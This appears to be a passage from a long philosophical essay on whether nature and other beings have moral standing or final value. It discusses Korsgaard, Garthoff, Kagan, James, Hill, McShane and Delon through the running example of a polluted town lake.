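In *The Human Condition* (1958), Hannah Arendt describes a craftsman who judges everything by its use. He fells a tree to get wood and uses the wood to make a table, which is useful for something else in turn. He can always add another step, but he cannot say what the whole series is for. Arendt borrows a question from the eighteenth-century writer Lessing, who asked what the use of use is. She concludes that "utility established as meaning generates meaninglessness", a passage that Sylvan uses as an epigraph in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*.

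Suppose the lake town keeps its water clean to catch fish, sells the fish to buy nets, and buys the nets to catch more fish. Each step makes sense given the next, but if nobody eats the fish or enjoys the work, the town has no reason to do any of it.

Arendt contrasts doing one thing "in order to" do another with acting "for the sake of" something. Sylvan argues that acting for the sake of something is the more basic relation. A man who goes to the fridge to get milk does so for the sake of getting milk, but someone who acts for the sake of a friend, or of equality, need not be trying to produce anything. Nothing can be a means to itself, so a chain of means must end in something that people value other than as a means. If the man could give no reason for wanting the milk, he would feel lost, or other people would think his values mad.

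Sylvan goes further and denies that there is any special principle of means-end rationality. When a child builds a toy house for fun, laying a block is part of building the house and buying the blocks was a precondition, so Sylvan thinks neither is strictly a means. The child's intention to lay the block is rational because it is part of something she is doing for the sake of a value. Sylvan contrasts her with someone who sees no value in writing a funding bid and has to manipulate himself into writing it for some later advantage. On this view, treating one's own actions purely as means is alienating and not fully rational.

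This seems too strong, since a man who takes foul-tasting medicine to get well is neither alienated nor irrational. Sylvan can answer that the man takes it for the sake of his health, but then the dispute is partly about what to call a means. The argument about standing needs only the weaker claim that means have a point only if something matters other than as a means.

That claim does not specify what matters in itself. Sylvan suggests that a good person's ultimate values might include equality, truth and happiness, and does not rule out that a bad person could rationally organise his life around domination. Sylvan also suspects that moral requirements do not follow from the structure of practical reasoning. Showing that other people matter in themselves therefore takes a further argument.

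### Korsgaard's reconstruction of Kant

Kant's Formula of Humanity requires people to treat humanity, in themselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. By "humanity" he means the capacity to set ends by rational choice, not membership of the human species. Korsgaard's *Valuing Our Humanity* (2021) restates and revises her 1986 reconstruction of Kant's argument for the formula. The argument runs roughly as follows.

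1. When I choose an end, I treat it as worth pursuing.
2. Most of my ends are simply things I want, and their worth is conditional on my choosing them.
3. So I treat my choice as giving them their worth.
4. In doing so, I treat myself, the chooser, as an end in itself.
5. Other people choose ends in the same way, so consistency requires me to treat them as ends in themselves too.

Suppose a woman decides to swim across the lake every morning. She doesn't think the world would be worse if nobody ever swam across it. But once she has chosen to, she gets up at five and thinks a neighbour who locks the jetty for fun has wronged her. She values the swim as an end, though its value does not come from the swim alone.

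Philosophers call this the regress argument because it traces the value of each thing back to what it depends on, until it reaches something whose value depends on nothing further. In *Why Must We Treat Humanity with Respect?*, Ridge quotes Korsgaard's statement that "the unconditioned condition of the goodness of anything is rational nature".

None of the five steps relies on a benefit that anyone gets from treating people as ends. The neighbour counts because he sets ends, and he would still count if he were of no use to the swimmer or if a machine could replace him. Korsgaard therefore rejects claim 3 of the original puzzle, that the only reasons for granting standing are benefits. She also avoids the mistake in the demon's case, because she argues that the way the swimmer pursues her own ends already commits her to believing that she and her neighbour matter, not that she would be better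 off believing it.

In 1986 Korsgaard was inclined to think step 4 showed that humanity has something like intrinsic value. She now thinks that valuing beings confer all value, so step 4 shows instead that people cannot value anything else without valuing themselves. People's standing then depends on an attitude, as the lake's did when it came only from the town's respect, but Korsgaard thinks that nobody who acts for reasons can give up this attitude.

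Timmermann (2006), in *Value without regress*, denies that Kant argued this way. He reads the passage as a survey of candidates for an objective end, and says Kant was wise not to think people are special because they confer value. If he is right, the argument is Korsgaard's rather than Kant's, but it might still be sound.

### Whether an agent can decline to call its ends good

A man could tell Korsgaard that he swims only because he wants to, without claiming that swimming is good or worth anyone's effort. Gauthier's bargainers, who need only have preferences, could say the same. If people can act on that basis, the argument fails at step 1.

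Korsgaard replies that human beings can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason, so the desire alone does not settle what they will do. In *The Value of Humanity*, Stern (2011) discusses her reasoning as a transcendental argument, one that moves from something a sceptic cannot help doing to what doing it presupposes. In the later version, Korsgaard bases the argument on "practical identities", the descriptions under which people value themselves, such as parent or friend. *Valuing humanity*, an essay that compares her with Kierkegaard, sets this version out in steps. The guardian of the lake has reason to test the water because she is its guardian. She could resign, but because she is a reflective being, she needs some identity to have reasons to live by. So in valuing any particular identity, she also values her humanity.

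Other defenders argue that the Formula of Humanity is a principle of pure practical reason, meaning that it binds every rational agent, whatever that agent wants. Their example is a woman who calmly eats a whole plate of cookies while judging that she ought to stop. She acts freely, and the taste partly explains what she does, but she can't explain why she is acting on the taste instead of her judgment. They conclude that people who fully govern themselves act on ends they judge to be good. Such people can then ask what makes those ends good, and these defenders think the only final answer is the value of rational choice itself.

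On this view, immorality involves a hidden contradiction. For example, a man gets his neighbour to mend his roof by falsely promising to repair the neighbour's cars. He treats the neighbour's power to choose as worth less than a mended roof, although the roof's value depends on the value of his own power to choose. He may never think about it, but he could not fully explain why the roof matters without contradicting himself.

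The man who simply wants to swim can reply that "I want to" is already a complete explanation, or that he never hoped to have one. Garthoff, in *Meriting Concern and Meriting Respect*, compares the demand for completeness with old arguments for God's existence, which hold that a chain of causes must begin with something uncaused. Someone who accepts that explanations stop somewhere doesn't need an unconditioned value. Even a person who insists on a final ground might find it in the pleasure of the swim or the beauty of the lake. Step 2 rules this out only by assuming that such things have no worth apart from that person's choice, which many philosophers deny.

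Even if people could not act without assuming that they matter, that assumption might be false. On Korsgaard's later view, there is no further fact about value that could make it false. But a reader who believes in such facts will want evidence that people matter, and showing that people cannot avoid assuming it does not provide that evidence.

### Whether a source of value must be valuable

Langton objects to the inference that whatever confers value must itself have value. The source of a property need not have that property. For example, a registrar can marry a couple without being married. So the swimmer might make her swim worthwhile by choosing it, without having any special worth herself.

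Korsgaard now says that her argument needs only an account of what valuing a person consists in, not the general principle that whatever makes things valuable must be valuable. To value a friend is, at least in part, to treat what the friend cares about as mattering. If the swimmer treats the swim as mattering only because she cares about it, she is treating herself as she would treat a friend she valued. This is a good answer to the example of the registrar, since presiding at weddings is not part of being married. But it shows only that the swimmer values herself, and Langton asked whether she has value.

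Langton thinks the question matters in the case of Maria von Herbert, a young Austrian woman who had studied Kant and wrote to him in despair in 1791. If people had value only because they conferred it on themselves, someone who had stopped valuing herself might seem to have none. Korsgaard can reply that Herbert was still acting for reasons when she wrote the letter, so she was still committed to her own value, whatever she felt. By step 5, everyone else was committed to it too. On this reply, Herbert still has value, but she has it because she and others are committed to it. Most people would say instead that others should value her because she matters.

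*A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value* (Erkan 2025) addresses this objection and related ones by Andrea Sangiovanni and Paul Guyer. On Erkan's reading, valuing an end means committing oneself to it or coming to care about it, which nobody could do without the ability to confer value. That explains why having ends requires this ability, but a critic could still ask why something indispensable must be valuable in its own right.

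Theunissen, in *The Value of Humanity*, thinks instead that people are valuable in the way that anything is, because they can be good for someone, and most fundamentally for themselves. In her view, the capacity to have final ends matters because it makes this possible. Her proposal bases people's value on a kind of benefit, but chiefly a benefit to the person whose value is in question, whereas claim 3 concerned benefits to others. Someone who doubts that the person counts will still ask why what is good for that person should concern anybody else.

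### From my agency to yours

Even if the swimmer accepts that she must value her own power of choice, she might still ask why she must value her neighbour's. People who are proud of their own intelligence, for example, do not have to protect everyone else's.

Korsgaard replies that the comparison with intelligence is misleading, because humanity works more like citizenship. A woman who claims the right to vote because she is a citizen cannot deny it to another citizen by saying that only her own citizenship counts. When the swimmer chooses an end, she claims, as a rational chooser, a right to decide what will be worth pursuing. Her neighbour is a rational chooser too, so he can claim the same right. Forcing him to do something is like depriving him of his vote, and deceiving him is like tampering with his ballot paper.

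The analogy works if the swimmer and her neighbour belong to the same country. A Frenchwoman can agree that citizenship gives Germans a vote in Germany without conceding that they may vote in France. Likewise, an egoist can consistently agree that his neighbour's choices make things worth pursuing for the neighbour, but deny that they make any claim on him.

Korsgaard thinks people usually claim more than this. They expect others not to interfere with their projects, and even to help when they are in need. The swimmer who complains about the locked jetty is claiming authority over her neighbour, so she can't consistently deny him the same authority over her. An egoist could avoid this by never complaining and breaking the lock if he is strong enough. The argument does not refute him, but few people could go through life without ever demanding that others treat them fairly.

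Garthoff thinks the argument can answer the egoist if it isn't meant to refute every possible sceptic. He starts from his own hobby, Scrabble. Playing it exercises the memory and enlarges the vocabulary, so it is a reasonable hobby to choose. But an enthusiast also cares about knowing which words contain a Q without a U. This knowledge has little general use, yet he isn't irrational to value it for its own sake, whereas someone who plays chess instead has no reason to. Garthoff infers that adopting a worthwhile aim helps to give it a final value that it would otherwise lack.

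Adopting an aim cannot be the only source of this value, because the aim must already have been worth choosing. Garthoff therefore also rejects Schmidtz's view that instrumental reasons can fully justify treating something as a final end. He thinks that remembering why one adopted such an end would undermine the conviction that it matters for its own sake. He compares adopting such an end to valuing a higher power for its own sake in order to stay sober.

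If rational capacities explain why Garthoff's aims have final value, they presumably do the same for everyone else's. He says that an egoist who accepted the explanation only in his own case would be like a physicist who found that every observed electron had a negative charge and supposed, for no reason, that other electrons had none. This is a good reply to someone who thinks that only his own aims are valuable, but it is less effective against an egoist who says that each person's aims are valuable for that person. To answer that egoist, Garthoff needs his next claim, that the ability to give aims final value is itself a kind of value that everyone must respect. He leaves part of its defence to other work.

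### Sheep, pigs and people

If the argument succeeds, it gives standing to every being that sets ends by rational choice. The fishing hamlet lost its standing on Gauthier's theory but has it on this argument, because the fishermen still choose how to live. The argument does not give standing to herons, which do not choose their ends by reflecting on reasons, or to a lake, which has no ends.

Kant concluded from this that animals are there for humans to use. In a 1786 essay on the beginnings of human history, he imagined the first man telling a sheep that nature had given it its skin for him, and from then on seeing animals as tools. Garthoff reports that Allen Wood, himself a Kantian, calls this the "ghastly inference". Arendt similarly objected that making humanity the supreme end allowed people to reduce all of nature to a means, which repeated the craftsman's outlook on a larger scale.

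Korsgaard argues that Kant overlooked part of what people claim when they act. She has developed the argument most fully in *Fellow Creatures* (2018), and in the 2021 essay she distinguishes two ways people treat themselves as ends. Once the swimmer has made a choice, she expects it to bind herself and others, which only a rational being can do. But in deciding what to choose, she was also guided by what was good for her. She treated warmth, food and freedom from pain as good absolutely, simply because they were good for her. Most of these are things any animal needs. Korsgaard concludes that people claim this second status as beings for whom things can be good or bad, and must therefore grant it to the other animals.

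A critic may say that people value these things only as goods for rational beings. Garthoff quotes Korsgaard's reply, which she owes to a suggestion by Allan Gibbard. In her example, you are about to lose your rational nature permanently and can decide now whether someone will torture you afterwards. Hardly anyone could say that the torture wouldn't matter. The example shows that people care about pain apart from its effect on their reasoning. But because you are choosing for your own future self, the example leaves open whether you must care about an animal that you will never become. To show that you must, Korsgaard again needs the step from one's own case to others'.

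In *Korsgaard's Expanded Regress Argument*, Kahn (2023) holds that the extension fails because Korsgaard cannot rule out a rival account of what people value, and the original regress gives that account some support. Garthoff doubts the extension because it assumes that everyone, on reflection, endorses pleasure and the absence of pain. Some Stoics, Buddhists and Christians have put little value on either.

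### Concern and respect

Garthoff proposes a basis for animals' standing that doesn't depend on human reason. He says everyone has reasons to promote their own well-being. Things can also be good or bad for a piano, and warm currents are good for hurricanes, but nobody has a reason to promote a hurricane's good for its own sake. He thinks the best explanation of the difference is that people are conscious. If consciousness makes a person's well-being a source of reasons, it does the same for a heron's.

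Garthoff says that conscious beings merit concern, which rules out indifference to how their lives go. Those that are rational also merit respect, which includes a settled disposition not to coerce, deceive or destroy them. A townsman who leaves a heron tangled in his net because he can't be bothered to free it fails to show it concern. Tricking the heron into a cage so that a vet can treat its wing does it no wrong, but tricking the swimmer into hospital for her own good fails to respect her. Garthoff takes no position on whether concern forbids killing animals for food.

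Because people merit both, Garthoff gives them a higher standing than other animals, which would explain why a rescuer should save a person before a heron. Korsgaard is warier of such rankings. She observes that pigs aren't missing out by not having poetry, just as humans aren't missing out by not rooting in straw, and thinks it makes no sense to call people superior by standards that apply only to people. They also disagree about where an animal's standing comes from. Korsgaard thinks it comes from what rational beings commit themselves to when they act, while Garthoff thinks it comes from the animal's own consciousness.

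Richard Kraut would extend standing to plants. He imagines a child who plans to burn down a forest just to destroy it, and thinks the harm to the trees is one reason to stop him. Garthoff replies that people would also worry about a child who smashed a doll or a beautiful rock formation. Kraut also admits that a plant's good is never a strong enough reason for anyone to go out of their way to promote it, and Garthoff doubts that such a weak claim amounts to standing.

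The case for a lake is weaker still, since a lake isn't alive. Both arguments can justify protecting it for the sake of the creatures that live in it. If the mill's waste would poison the herons, the town owes it to them to take that seriously, even if nobody enjoys watching them. But suppose the mill moved the herons, and any fish that can feel, to a cleaner lake nearby where they did just as well. Neither Korsgaard's argument nor Garthoff's would then give the town any reason to turn down the 12 for the lake's own sake.

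## Whether usefulness or human interest can make a thing valuable for its own sake

The town might have a reason, independent of anyone's claims, to refuse the 12. The lake could be valuable for its own sake, as a painting is, because of what it has done for people. Traditional theories rule this out because they hold that such value comes only from a thing's internal properties. In *Rethinking intrinsic value*, Kagan (1998) argues that philosophers should at least leave open the possibility that such value sometimes depends on a thing's relations to other things, and even on its usefulness.

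### Lincoln's pen

Kagan's best-known example is the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation, his 1863 order declaring enslaved people in the rebel states free. Kagan suggests that because the pen helped to bring about a great good, it now has value as an end, and that the world is richer for its existence, although it served its purpose long ago. In a passage that Tucker quotes, Kagan adds that without this history the pen would probably have no such value.

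If Kagan is right, the pen's value passes the usefulness test. The pen would keep its value after the nib broke, and a museum wouldn't exchange it for one that writes better. So a thing can be valuable because it was once useful, even after it stops being useful. Suppose the lake's fish and water kept the townspeople alive during a siege two centuries ago. Their descendants might value the lake for that even after the fish died out, and the engineer's fish farm couldn't replace it, since no fish farm fed anyone during the siege.

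Usefulness alone is not enough, because a pen that signs a parking fine does its job just as well as Lincoln's did. What the thing was used for must also matter. The result is different when the value depends on present usefulness. Kagan's other examples include a capable racing car and skill in cooking. Korsgaard suggests that people value enamelled frying pans partly for their own sake, but only on condition that frying pans are useful. The owner of such a pan might refuse to swap it for a plain one that cooks better. But if everyone stopped cooking, frying pans would no longer be useful, and on Korsgaard's account the pan would lose its value as an end.

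In *A Distinction in Value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) defend a broader claim with examples that don't rely on usefulness. A dress may be valuable because it belonged to Princess Diana, and a wilderness because no human being has touched it. A critic may say that people value the dress only as a means of feeling connected to Diana. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that someone who idolises her does not simply find the dress useful, and that people would still value the wilderness even if they could never visit it.

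Rarity is a harder case. In 1965 the philosopher Monroe Beardsley observed that the post office could destroy the value of a rare stamp by printing a few hundred million more, and concluded that the stamp is not valuable for its own sake. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen answer that he is assuming the traditional view, which is in dispute. Michael Zimmerman asks why a stamp's rarity should give it value for its own sake when its other relations, such as its role in getting letters delivered, do not. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen call this a fair worry and leave it to a fuller theory of what is valuable. Persson (2001) points out that rarity seems to make good things better, but a hideous clear-cut does not become better or worse in itself when loggers clear other areas just as hideously. Perhaps rarity adds nothing to a thing's own value and only makes its loss harder to repair.

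Things valued for their history may also be easier to replace than the pen example suggests. In *Engaging with the Past*, Matthes questions the common assumption that such things are irreplaceable. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen note that each of Napoleon's hats may be worth considerably less if many have survived. A museum that lost one might be content with another.

Tucker raises the same objection to the pen example as to the mink coat. The pen's value would derive from the value of freeing slaves, so he counts it as sentimental and not final. A defender can reply that the curator who looks after the pen cares about it because of the emancipation, but not as a way of promoting emancipation, and that this may be all that caring about it for its own sake requires. Tucker would say she cares about the pen because it is fitting to care about something else, which he thinks rules out caring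 about it for its own sake. So the disagreement is largely about whether value can be both derived and final. Tucker also concedes that it is unclear how to apply his argument to a forest untouched by humans, since the forest's value doesn't obviously come from the value of anything else.

### Whether the object or a fact has the value

Defenders of the traditional view can also reply that the fact that an untouched wilderness exists is valuable, not the wilderness itself. Being untouched is a relation between the wilderness and people, but it is an internal feature of the fact. The fact's value then depends only on its internal properties, as the tradition requires. Kagan seems to think this reply might succeed. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reject it, and say that if it succeeded, there would be little point in arguing for final values that are not intrinsic.

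They object that the reply gets the explanation backwards. If it is good that the wilderness exists, this is because the wilderness is valuable. In some cases the existence of a valuable thing may not be good. Kant held that someone can judge a thing beautiful without thinking its existence is valuable. Similarly, people may think that nobody should destroy Diana's dress without thinking that the world is better for containing it.

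It is also unclear which fact is supposed to have the value. It might be good that the lake exists, or good that it continues to exist now that it is there, or merely bad if someone wilfully destroys it. If the lake were silting up naturally, the second would give the town a reason to pay for dredging, but the third would not. Persson suggested a simpler candidate, the fact that the thing has the property people value it for. But few people who treasure the dress think the fact that it once belonged to Diana is itself valuable.

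Philosophers have had reasons for assigning value to facts rather than things. Many think that to be valuable is to be worth preferring or promoting, and people seem to prefer and promote states of affairs. For instance, someone who prefers an apple to an orange prefers eating the apple. Values are also easier to add up if they all belong to the same kind of thing. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, following Marcia Baron, answer that different values call for different responses. People can cherish a dress, protect a wilderness or respect a person, and these responses are directed at the thing or the person. This seems right about how people respond to valuable things, but it gives no common measure to anyone who has to compare a wilderness with a hospital.

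### Being part of a human life

Conservationists disagree about whether to appeal to nature's own value or to human interests. In a 2007 editorial, scientists including Gretchen Daily and Paul Ehrlich wrote that talk of "nature for nature's sake" reaches only people who already agree. They recommended appealing to "ecosystem services", the benefits nature supplies to people. Others, such as Douglas McCauley, thought that lasting progress depended on protecting nature for its own sake. James argues in *Protecting Nature for the Sake of Human Beings* that both sides usually assume, mistakenly, that protecting a natural thing for people's sake must mean protecting it as a means.

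James illustrates the alternative with the ceiling fresco of the Sistine Chapel. Michelangelo's scaffolding was valuable because it helped him paint the fresco. *The Creation of Adam*, the fresco's centrepiece, also owes some of its value to the fresco, but as a part of it rather than a cause. James calls this kind of value constitutive. A natural thing has it when it is part of something valuable about human life.

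His evidence comes from the British government's attempt to sell England's public forests. In October 2010, ministers introduced a bill that would have allowed the sale. More than half a million people signed a petition against it, and in February 2011 the government withdrew the relevant clauses. An independent panel then asked the public for its views on forests and received over 42,000 responses. Many people mentioned benefits such as slowing climate change, but others described forests as part of their heritage or of the nation's identity. One wrote that "the forest is a part of me", much as the Whanganui iwi say of their river. James accepts that people could be wrong about this, but thinks it too sceptical to suppose they always are.

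Martha Nussbaum and William FitzPatrick make the stronger claim that some engagement with nature is essential to a flourishing human life. James doubts this, because a person who loved sculpture and painting but was unmoved by landscapes might still flourish. He claims only that some natural things are part of what is valuable in some people's lives.

James adds to the usual list of benefits a kind of value that a substitute could not provide. Michelangelo could have used any scaffolding of the right height, but a different centrepiece would have made a different fresco. Likewise, the engineer's filtration plant and fish farm could provide the lake's practical benefits but could not take its place in the town's history, and neither could a substitute that merely pleased people as much. Economists sometimes count the "existence value" of whales, the satisfaction people get from knowing that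 whales exist. James replies that this still treats whales as a means to satisfaction. If only satisfaction mattered, a convincing false report that the whales were thriving would do as well as the whales themselves.

However, the result depends on what the lake is part of. If it is part of the story of a town whose founders settled on its shore, no other lake will do. If it is part of a way of life that includes swimming and quiet evenings, a cleaner lake two miles away might do better. The founders' descendants may also come to care more about the mill's football club, and the lake will then no longer be part of anything they value. Artificial things can have constitutive value too, since the plastic trees on Tribe's boulevard might be part of home for a generation that grew up there.

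James also allows that constitutive value can be outweighed. The holy rats in a temple in the Indian town of Deshnoke, about twenty thousand of them, are integral to religious practice there, but they might still do more harm than good overall if they spread disease among the worshippers. So the lake's place in the town's history does not determine how much the town should give up for it.

Constitutive value may not be final value. Delon (2015), in *Against Moral Intrinsicalism*, defines final value as value that a thing neither derives from something else nor has merely as part of a valuable whole. On that definition, a forest that matters only as part of the nation's heritage has no final value, even though it isn't a means to anything. James does not need to disagree, since he is looking for an alternative to both usefulness and value for nature's own sake. He also uses "for the sake of"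 broadly enough to cover acting for the sake of convenience, and convenience has no good of its own.

### The man who paved his garden

*Ideals of Human Excellence and Preserving Natural Environments* (Hill 1983) begins with a wealthy man who bought a house surrounded by flowers and shaded by a huge old avocado tree. The grass needed cutting and the man wanted more sun, so he cut everything down and covered the yard with asphalt. Hill wondered what sort of person would do that. He thinks the question still arises even if replacing a natural environment does as much good as keeping it and violates nobody's rights. He doesn't appeal to the interests of plants, because he denies that plants have interests in any morally relevant sense.

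Hill compares the man to a grandson who pretends to be devoted to his grandmother until he inherits her money, then secretly spits on her grave. The spitting may harm nobody and violate no rights, but it reveals something bad about him. Hill thinks indifference to nature is not itself a vice, but often indicates that a person lacks traits that virtues depend on. To become humble, for example, people must learn to feel that some things matter apart from their effects on themselves and their friends. Someone who sees all of insentient nature as a resource has probably not learned this. Hill also thinks people who accept that they are natural creatures, who grow and die like other living things, have less desire to replace natural surroundings with artificial ones.

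Hill imagines a critic who hikes in the Sierras and photographs wildflowers, but thinks that if all sentient beings were to die tomorrow, people might as well blow up the plants too. Hill finds no logical error in this, but he replies that when something gives people joy, they commonly come to cherish it for its own sake, as they do mementos. A man who had enjoyed the redwoods but was ready to blow them up would lack this tendency, and Hill suspects he would also be slow to feel grateful to people who were good to him.

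Hill assumes that the benefits are equal, so showing that a substitute could provide the lake's benefits doesn't answer him. He can still ask what sort of person would accept the fish farm without any regret for the lake. But other things could form character as the lake does, since Hill says that people also learn to value things for their own sake through experience with other people and animals. He also gives no systematic evidence for his generalisations linking attitudes to nature with virtues, and he admits exceptions. His argument would give nobody a reason to criticise a geologist who was modest and grateful to her friends but thought of lakes only as reservoirs.

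The comparison with the grandson also raises a problem. Spitting on the grave reveals a fault largely because his grandmother deserved better from him, and spitting on a pavement would reveal much less. If paving the garden reveals a similar fault, presumably the garden deserved better too, but Hill wants to avoid relying on any such claim. Without it, indifference to gardens is only something that often accompanies ingratitude to people. Hill concludes only that anyone who values humility, gratitude and sensitivity to others has reason to promote the love of nature. This reason rests on a benefit of loving nature, like the improvement in character that Tribe hoped for, and does not show that nature merits love.

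### Policies and feelings

Bryan Norton, the pragmatist whom Callicott criticised, thought that little depends on settling such questions. He defended a broad human-centred ethics in which people can criticise their passing preferences in light of considered ideals. In *Toward Unity among Environmentalists* (1991), he proposed a "convergence hypothesis" that people who consider the full range of human values over the long term will support the same policies as people who value nature for its own sake. The mill's five-year lease fits the hypothesis well, since the town would have lost far more than the mill paid.

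Convergence could fail where a substitute is good enough. If the filtration plant and fish farm gave the town everything it got from the lake, human interests would favour letting the mill pollute, while any claims the herons had would still count against the pollution. Norton could answer that no substitute provides everything, because people would also lose part of their history and a chance to become less self-important. This may often be true, but if defenders of convergence answer every apparent conflict by finding another human value, it becomes hard to say what would count as evidence against their view. Even if every human value were counted, Hill's critic would have no reason to spare the plants after the last people had died, unless those values include wanting nature to outlast humanity.

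In "Anthropocentrism vs. Nonanthropocentrism" (2007), Katie McShane argued that the choice between the two would matter even if they led to the same policies, because ethics also concerns how people should feel. She thinks human-centred theories misdescribe attitudes such as love, respect and awe. Loving something partly means regarding it as mattering independently of one's own interests. If a woman told her friend that he mattered only because he was good for her, he could fairly doubt that she loved him. A guardian who loves the lake and accepts a human-centred theory would have to conclude either that she is mistaken about the lake or that her feeling isn't really love.

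This objection most damages defences of nature that mention only its services. It does less damage to Kagan's view, because people can love an old friend partly for what they have been through together, and the guardian can likewise love the lake partly for what it did during the siege. James's view falls between these two. A guardian who protects the lake only because it is part of the town's identity may seem to care chiefly about the town.

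McShane's argument concerns what these attitudes involve, and people can have such attitudes towards things that don't merit them. Different attitudes are also merited under different conditions. The guardian is not mistaken to love the lake for its own sake if it has final value, but the lake must have standing for her to be right to respect it as something that people can wrong.

### What people owe to a painting

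Delon follows Kamm in separating final value from moral status. He holds that people can damage the *Mona Lisa*, the Parthenon or the Grand Canyon but cannot harm them, and that nobody owes them anything. So even if the siege gave the lake final value, a town that polluted it would not wrong the lake. Like a museum that threw away Lincoln's pen, the town would destroy something valuable and might wrong the people who cared about it.

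If people can wrong a being, its relations might still affect what they owe it. Jeff McMahan denies that relations can affect moral status itself, and Delon sets out the case in three steps.

1. A being's moral status is something that every agent has to take into account.
2. The reasons it provides are agent-neutral, meaning that they do not depend on who the agent is or how the agent is related to the being.
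3. Extrinsic properties cannot be the basis of agent-neutral reasons.

If all three are true, relations provide only agent-relative reasons, like a father's special reason to feed his own daughter, and cannot ground moral status. McMahan therefore asks what morally sensitive Martians with no ties to anyone on Earth would owe to human beings with severe cognitive disabilities. He holds that people should treat animals with comparable capacities at least as well. The position is appealing because people have long used relations such as race, popularity and usefulness to exclude others.

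Delon replies that this history discredits some relations but not all, and that supporters of the third step rarely defend it directly. His examples are a Vermeer painting and the California redwoods, whose rarity and history are extrinsic but still give everyone a reason not to destroy them. These examples seem to refute the third step as it stands. But McMahan could restrict it to reasons that come from what people owe to a being. Nobody owes anything to a Vermeer, so Delon also needs examples of beings with moral status.

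His clearest examples concern vulnerability. A vase is fragile because of its internal structure, so an exact duplicate would be equally fragile. But two identical animals can differ in vulnerability if their surroundings differ. Suppose one mouse is in a laboratory cage with no food because its keeper has left, while its duplicate lives in a barn full of grain. Anyone who finds the caged mouse has a reason to feed it, and Delon would say they owe this to the mouse. The reason is agent-neutral, but it depends on the mouse's situation.

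Delon also appeals to special relationships. He has stronger reasons to care for his own cat than for other cats, and McMahan would call those reasons agent-relative. But Delon points out that parents can care for their children only if other people provide schools and health care and recognise that parents may put their own children first. Similarly, everyone has some reason not to interfere with the care that people give their pets. If Delon neglected his cat, he would wrong it, and anyone would have a reason to prevent the neglect or to blame him.

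McMahan might answer that both mice have the same status, because both can suffer in the same ways, and that the cage affects only what their status requires of people. A swimmer who starts to drown needs a rope, but nobody would say that her moral status has risen. Delon holds that a being's status consists in people's obligations to it, so a difference in obligations is a difference in status. The dispute is partly about the word "status". But it matters in practice whether people can owe more to an animal they bred to depend on them than to its wild counterpart, and Delon is surely right that they can.

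Here a being's past usefulness can affect what people owe to it. Scientists breed laboratory mice for their usefulness, and the breeding and confinement make the mice dependent. When the experiment ends, the mice are no longer useful, but they still need someone to feed them. Delon also quotes Ronald Sandler's suggestion that people may owe gratitude and loyalty to a thing because of its history. Most people would say something similar about an old plough horse. If lakes had a good of their own, the town might owe this one more because of the siege. Delon notes that some environmentalists believe people can harm ecosystems, but he attributes moral status only to beings with needs, interests or well-being.

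The mice and the horse can suffer, so people could wrong them even before they were useful. Lincoln's pen also depends on its curator, because its metal would corrode without her. But if she neglected it, she would wrong only the people she was looking after it for.
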